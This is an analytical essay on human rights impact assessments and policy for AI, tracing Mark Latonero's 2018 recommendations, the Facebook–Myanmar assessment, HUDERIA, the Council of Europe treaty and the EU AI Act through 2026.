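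The criticism of BSR's omissions is convincing because a study of Facebook's influence in Myanmar should have examined how Facebook chose what people saw. It is less clear how much News Feed added to the violence. Latonero and Agarwal do not measure this, and the UN mission called for an independent investigation of how far messages on Facebook had led to violence. Latonero and Agarwal argue, in effect, that assessors need not prove that an AI system caused harm, which would be exceedingly difficult, because a company is responsible if it contributed to the harm. But an assessor still needs some evidence that the company contributed, and Facebook held most of the data.

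### Why the method is still immature

Latonero recommended impact assessments in 2018, but by 2021 he and Agarwal, a human rights lawyer, were asking whether they might become a form of ethics washing. They concluded that assessments of AI were "only in their infancy" and that the usual methods would fail.

Assessments are also hard to time, because companies update AI systems frequently and the data changes too, whereas a mine changes slowly. Before launch, assessors can't foresee everything users will do. By the time they study the product in use, it may be too entrenched to change. In the Rohingya's case, the assessment came after the expulsions. Latonero and Agarwal therefore want assessments to continue from design to maintenance. They would start by describing the human rights situation before the company enters a market, a baseline that could mark a country as a "hot spot". David Kaye,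 then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, had similarly recommended in 2018 that companies carry out an assessment before they develop or buy an AI system.

Assessors also lack an agreed way to tell whether an algorithm has affected someone's rights. The algorithm may disadvantage a group that no law recognises, or only part of a group. In one of Latonero and Agarwal's examples, a system treats two ethnic groups alike on average but treats their children differently, which nobody discovers without testing for it. Latonero and Agarwal want computer scientists and social scientists to work with human rights specialists, who could not recommend changes to the software on their own. They also want developers to document their choices. Records of the training data might show, for example, that it included people's religion or ethnicity.

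Latonero and Agarwal also recommend that senior managers commit publicly to human rights and make engineering, policy and marketing teams act on the findings. They say governments should consider making due diligence compulsory, with rules on when assessments take place, and should assess the AI they buy or build. They cite a 2017 French law that requires large companies to look for and prevent human rights harms in their own work and that of their business partners. If a company refuses to cooperate, civil society groups could try to assess its system from outside, though they would need money and new techniques.

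The Myanmar case supports the recommendations about power more strongly than the one about baseline studies. Latonero and Agarwal argue that a baseline study would have revealed the danger before Facebook entered the country. That is very likely true, but local groups warned Facebook about the danger for years and it did too little. Facebook might have responded the same way to an earlier report unless someone had the authority to delay the launch or change News Feed.

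### The Council of Europe's method

The most developed official method is HUDERIA, a risk and impact assessment covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, the intergovernmental organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal, and the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024.

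The guidance has two parts, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page. The Methodology sets out general concepts and processes for finding, judging and reducing risks. The Model, which the committee planned to develop in 2025, adds practical tools and recommendations that an organisation can scale to its needs. In June 2025 the Council of Europe launched a HUDERIA Academy and an online platform to help people apply the method, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*.

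Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives recruitment as an example. If a hiring system is biased against some groups, the organisation using it draws up a plan to reduce the risk, perhaps by adjusting the algorithm or adding human checks. The organisation must then reassess the system regularly as the technology and circumstances change.

HUDERIA adopts several of the changes Latonero and Agarwal wanted. It covers the whole life cycle of a system, suits public bodies as well as companies, and is meant to connect human rights standards with the technical frameworks engineers already use to manage risk. Because it includes democracy and the rule of law, assessors can also consider damage to public debate that no single user could easily complain about. In Myanmar, that would have given them a reason to examine the effects of one company's software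 selecting most of a country's news.

HUDERIA does not meet the demand for compulsory measures. The Council of Europe describes it as stand-alone guidance with no legal effect. A company can ignore it, or use it and disregard the results, unless national law requires otherwise.

### Do assessments change products?

Microsoft carried out an impact assessment of its AI work, and Facebook commissioned others for Indonesia, Cambodia and Sri Lanka. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, wrote in 2020 that principles which stay on paper are "meaningless" and that Google conducted independent human rights assessments of new products. These examples show that companies were willing to pay for assessments, but not that they changed their products as a result.

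Myanmar offers better evidence, since Facebook listed what it had done in response to BSR. It created a separate human rights policy for content moderation and expanded its Myanmar team, adding more reviewers who spoke Burmese. Both changes were probably useful. But Zuckerberg had promised the extra reviewers in April 2018, about seven months before Facebook published the assessment, so BSR wasn't solely responsible for the changes. Pressure from campaigners, senators and UN investigators may have mattered more. Latonero and Agarwal also found that none of the changes involved re-examining Facebook's AI systems or its business model.

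To show that an assessment had changed a product, a company would have to publish its original plans, the assessors' findings and the changes it then made. Latonero and Agarwal ask companies to be open about failed assessments as well as successful ones. They also say that access to companies' assessments would help researchers compare the method with other ways of checking algorithms.

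## Reception and influence on AI policy

In 2018, several groups argued for basing AI policy on human rights, so the idea's later spread is weak evidence that Latonero's report caused it. A few researchers and campaigners have credited the report or the April 2018 workshop that came before it. No law, UN resolution or national AI strategy is known to cite either.

### Who credited Latonero's work

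Access Now published its own report in November 2018, a month after Latonero's. In the introduction, Andersen mentions that Access Now took part in the workshop and quotes one of the workshop's aims, to "consider the value of human rights in the AI space". But Access Now was already committed to the idea, having helped draft the Toronto Declaration that spring. Its report also relied more on legislation than Latonero's did. Its recommendations cover data protection rules and separate safeguards for governments and companies, whereas he mentioned regulation only as a possibility. The acknowledgement does not show that the workshop changed Access Now's position.

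Prabhakaran and colleagues come closest to stating an influence, naming the workshop among the earlier efforts they "draw inspiration from". They worked at Google, DeepMind, the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute DAIR, so by 2022 the idea had reached some of the technical researchers Latonero wanted to persuade. Similar to one of his recommendations, they also called for "translational" research to connect human rights with the terms engineers use, such as fairness and consent.

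Su cites the report itself in a footnote listing six examples of work since 2018 that supports a rights-based approach, including papers by Mathias Risse, Eileen Donahoe and Christiaan van Veen. The footnote is good evidence that scholars regard the report as one of the early works on the subject, but it doesn't show that Su's argument depends on the report. She adds that, with a few exceptions, nobody had made clear what the approach would look like in practice.

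### Other rights-based work of 2018 and 2019

Three earlier documents on AI and human rights were published too soon to draw on Latonero's report. The Toronto Declaration appeared five months before it, and David Kaye's UN report on AI followed in August 2018. In September the Berkman Klein Center published *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (2018), which examined how AI could help some people enjoy a right while harming others. It also pointed out that an accurate system can still be unfair, because accurate data may reflect old injustices.

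Latonero could have influenced the works of 2019, but their arguments were widely available elsewhere by then. Donahoe and Megan Metzger wrote an article that year proposing human rights as a framework for governing AI. In April the free expression group ARTICLE 19 published *Governance with teeth*, on how human rights could strengthen AI ethics and technical research on fairness. Saslow and Lorenz's brief followed in September.

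Many of these people knew each other. Corinne Cath, who wrote with van Veen for Data & Society's site in May 2018, later taught a tutorial with Latonero. Access Now connects the workshop to the Toronto Declaration. Latonero therefore more plausibly helped a small community develop a shared argument than originated it himself, and his contribution can't be cleanly separated from everyone else's.

The human rights approach had its clearest success with civil society groups and intergovernmental bodies. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a later Berkman Klein survey of 36 sets of AI principles, which found that these two groups relied most heavily on human rights. Three of the five civil society documents explicitly adopted a human rights framework, and a fourth discussed risks to human rights.

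The European Commission's expert group on AI based its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on the fundamental rights in European and international law, but then derived four ethical principles and seven requirements from them. OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?* calls this a missed opportunity, because words such as "fairness" are open to many interpretations. It suggests that competition with the United States and China made governments reluctant to use language that might seem to constrain innovation. The expert group itself explained that it wanted to publish quickly enough to inform the debate, and that it did not intend the guidelines to replace regulation. The EU did later pass a law on AI.

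### Limited uptake by 2020

AI fairness researchers paid little attention to human rights in this period. Prabhakaran and colleagues surveyed 138 items from the FAT* conference and found one paper and two tutorials that engaged with human rights scholarship. Another 12 papers used the phrase "human rights" without discussing it further.

One of the two tutorials was almost certainly Latonero's own, because a session that Cath-Speth, Latonero and colleagues presented at the 2020 conference matches the survey's description. They asked the audience to consider researchers at a technology company who develop face recognition software that a police force then uses. They presented human rights as complementary to research on fairness and accountability, which is consistent with the place Latonero gave ethics in 2018. If the match is right, only two of the 138 items show anyone else at the conference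 taking up the approach.

Governments mentioned human rights more often but promised little. Donahoe's centre at Stanford and Global Partners Digital studied more than two dozen national AI strategies. According to Stanford HAI's *Governments Aren't Yet Serious About AI's Risk to Human Rights* (2020), most of the strategies acknowledged ethical concerns and risks to human rights. The American strategy, for instance, called for protecting "civil liberties, privacy and American values". Very few governments committed to analysing those risks systematically, let alone reducing them or imposing consequences for violations. Norway, Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands emphasised human rights most, but even they had no concrete plans.

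This was still some progress since the 2017 study that van Veen and Cath cited, which found no references to the human rights framework in three official AI plans. The two studies covered different documents, so the comparison is rough. Neither measures how governments responded to Latonero, because several countries had written their strategies before his report was published in October 2018. But the 2020 study shows that, two years later, governments had largely not met his main request to write a duty to protect fundamental rights into national AI policy.

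### Latonero's later posts

Latonero had more direct ways to influence policy after he left Data & Society. He was a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy in 2019–2020 and published his Myanmar paper there in 2021. He also advised the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and civil society groups, and was a senior consultant to the UN human rights office and the Secretary-General's office. Potomac Officers Club's *NIST Hires Mark Latonero as Senior Adviser for AI, International Cooperation* reports that he helped the Secretary-General's office develop policies on human rights due diligence for digital technology. Of his posts, this one is the most clearly connected to his 2018 recommendations.

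He then joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. FedScoop's *NIST adds senior policy advisor for artificial intelligence* describes his job as coordinating with policymakers and standards organisations abroad and advising on the risks and effects of AI. At NIST he worked on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. He next became deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office, where he helped lead international AI policy and worked on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

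In April 2024 Latonero became head of international engagement at the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his task was to help countries align their guidance, testing and standards for AI, and to build a scientific network for AI safety. The announcement mentions human rights only in the name of the UN office where he had worked. Several people shaped each of these projects, so his involvement alone is weak evidence that his ideas influenced them. He seems to have continued working on international cooperation, one theme of the 2018 report, in jobs that were mostly about managing risk.

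### The State Department's 2024 profile

The U.S. Department of State's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which applies the NIST framework to human rights, is a better test of Latonero's influence. It was published on 25 July 2024, while he was at the AI Safety Institute. The department favored using human rights to manage AI risk because they apply everywhere, they are relevant to companies as well as governments, and many of the risks from AI are risks to rights. It also acknowledged a gap in translating human rights concepts for technologists, which Latonero had asked lawyers and engineers to close.

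The State Department attached human rights tasks to the four functions of the NIST framework, which are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For example, if a welfare office wanted software to flag suspicious claims, under Govern it would publish a policy on AI and human rights and decide in advance how to retire the software if complaints showed that it was harming claimants. Under Map, it would consult the people affected before designing the software and then decide whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it would assess the software's effects, such as how often honest claimants are flagged. Under Manage, it would deal with the most serious problems first.

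The decision under Map partly answers Su's complaint that assessments tend to leave out the question of whether to build a system at all. The answer is partial because the guidance was voluntary, so a welfare office could skip the question or ignore what claimants told it.

The State Department's profile strongly resembles Latonero's recommendations, but the department could easily have reached the same position without him. It took its recommended actions from the NIST framework and from sources such as the UN Guiding Principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. It does not mention Latonero when explaining why human rights matter for AI. He had worked on the NIST framework, and the day after the profile appeared, NIST published a plan he had co-written for international work on AI standards. He was well placed to contribute to the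 profile, but there is no clear sign that he did.

The State Department also observed that existing AI frameworks had not relied heavily on the work of specialists in human rights due diligence. Latonero's workshop had brought such specialists together with technology companies about six years earlier, and he had also worked on the most important American framework.

Political support for the profile ended soon afterwards. Risse recounts that the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order within days of taking office in January 2025. The order had required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government and directed agencies to assess AI's implications for civil rights. Under the order that replaced it, the government's role was to enable AI development. In June 2025 the Commerce Department re-established the AI Safety Institute as CAISI, dropping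 the word "safety" from its name.

The State Department keeps the profile in an archive of material from 2021 to 2025 that it does not update. New administrations routinely archive their predecessors' pages, so archiving the profile isn't a formal withdrawal. Organisations can still use the guidance, but the government that wrote it no longer promotes it. Latonero's work on standards lasted a little longer, since NIST lists him as a co-author of the April 2025 version of the standards plan.

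### International commitments in late 2026

Human rights are now an established part of the language of international AI policy. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution by consensus that called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, issued a statement on AI and human rights in 2025. Latonero had asked governments to argue for rights in multilateral bodies, and many did so through these texts. Neither text is legally binding, and governments that use AI for mass surveillance supported the UN resolution.

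The UN also created two mechanisms for AI governance in 2025, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue. The Dialogue included a session on human rights when it met in Geneva in July 2026. In CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*, the civil society alliance CIVICUS criticises the UN's approach for leaving significant gaps, especially on military and surveillance uses. Governments can discuss such problems at the Dialogue, but it can't order anyone to fix them.

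The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI goes further because it is a treaty. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with chapters on legal remedies and risk management. Governments began signing it in September 2024. When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories. They include the EU, European countries, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, but not China.

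A country must ratify the treaty as well as sign it to be bound by it. By 23 October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, five parties must ratify the treaty, at least three of them Council of Europe member states, and a further three months must then pass before it enters into force. The EU is not a member state, so four more parties, including at least three member states, still had to ratify. Even if they had all done so on 23 October, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

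The treaty also lets each party choose whether to apply its principles and obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose. Norway has declared that it will apply them directly, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply them by implementing its AI Act, so the treaty may add little to what EU law already requires of companies selling AI there. It could matter more in countries that have no comparable law, if they ratify it.

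Companies can also work with the Council of Europe voluntarily. In October 2026, Microsoft and the Council of Europe signed an agreement to cooperate in promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Microsoft was among the companies that had issued ethics principles in early 2018, so the agreement suggests that the language of human rights has become more acceptable to companies. It is too recent to show any effect on Microsoft's products.

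### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, turns some of what Latonero recommended as good practice into legal duties. The Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, exploiting people's psychological vulnerabilities, and predicting solely from profiling that someone will commit a crime. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment, education, policing, migration and essential services, including human oversight, data standards and, in some cases, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights.

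There is little reason to credit Latonero with this. The European Commission had already promised in April 2018 to base its ethical guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and EU law has a long tradition of protecting rights. The Act is evidence that his approach was workable, but weaker evidence that his report was influential.

Critics think the Act protects rights unevenly. Global Issues' *AI Governance* (2025) objects that it allows limited use of live face recognition, with safeguards that human rights groups consider inadequate. Risse points to exceptions for national security and to AI systems that process asylum claims, where a mistake can be especially serious for the applicant. These gaps matter because they concern the state's power over people, which human rights law was created to limit. Risse also doubts that national regulators will have the expertise to supervise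 complex systems.

Other EU laws fill some of the gaps. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks they pose to society, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. Risse notes its particular focus on recommender systems, the software that selects what users see. Facebook's assessors left this software out of their work on Myanmar. The Act would not have protected people there, however, because it covers only services offered in the EU.

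### Has global AI governance failed human rights?

Risse wrote in 2018 that human rights needed a larger place in AI policy, and his 2026 commentary reviews what has happened since. He concludes that none of the three main regulatory systems genuinely serves human rights, because each meets "at most two" of three conditions: enforcement power, leading technology and a commitment to rights. The United States, for instance, has serious failings in its commitment to rights.

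Risse's case is strongest on China and the United States. He points out that China exports AI surveillance technology to other governments, so the harm extends well beyond China. American laws on health data, credit and discrimination restrict some uses of AI. But he argues that these laws were designed for separate industries, whereas AI combines data across all of them, and that they mainly protect consumers and fair markets.

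The argument is less convincing on the EU. Risse treats technological power as necessary for regulation to serve human rights, yet governments often regulate products that foreign companies make. He acknowledges that companies change their products to keep access to the European market. The EU can therefore protect people from many harmful uses of AI within its borders, even if it has less influence over how American and Chinese companies train their models. Its limited power may explain why the protection is incomplete, but doesn't show that its regulation fails to serve rights at all.

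Risse also overstates the extent of existing legal agreement when he writes that all three jurisdictions have ratified the human rights framework. The United States and China have each ratified only one of the two covenants, and the EU itself is a party to neither. His point that governments lack the will to use human rights law is therefore more serious, because two of the three have not fully accepted that law.

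He considers a global moratorium on the most advanced AI sensible, but admits that without a plan for achieving it, it is only "a wish". His more practical proposals are mandatory reporting of serious AI failures, bans on exporting AI for mass surveillance and on fully autonomous decisions to kill, and a fund to help poorer countries govern AI. These are narrower than a general commitment to human rights, so they may be easier to negotiate and check.
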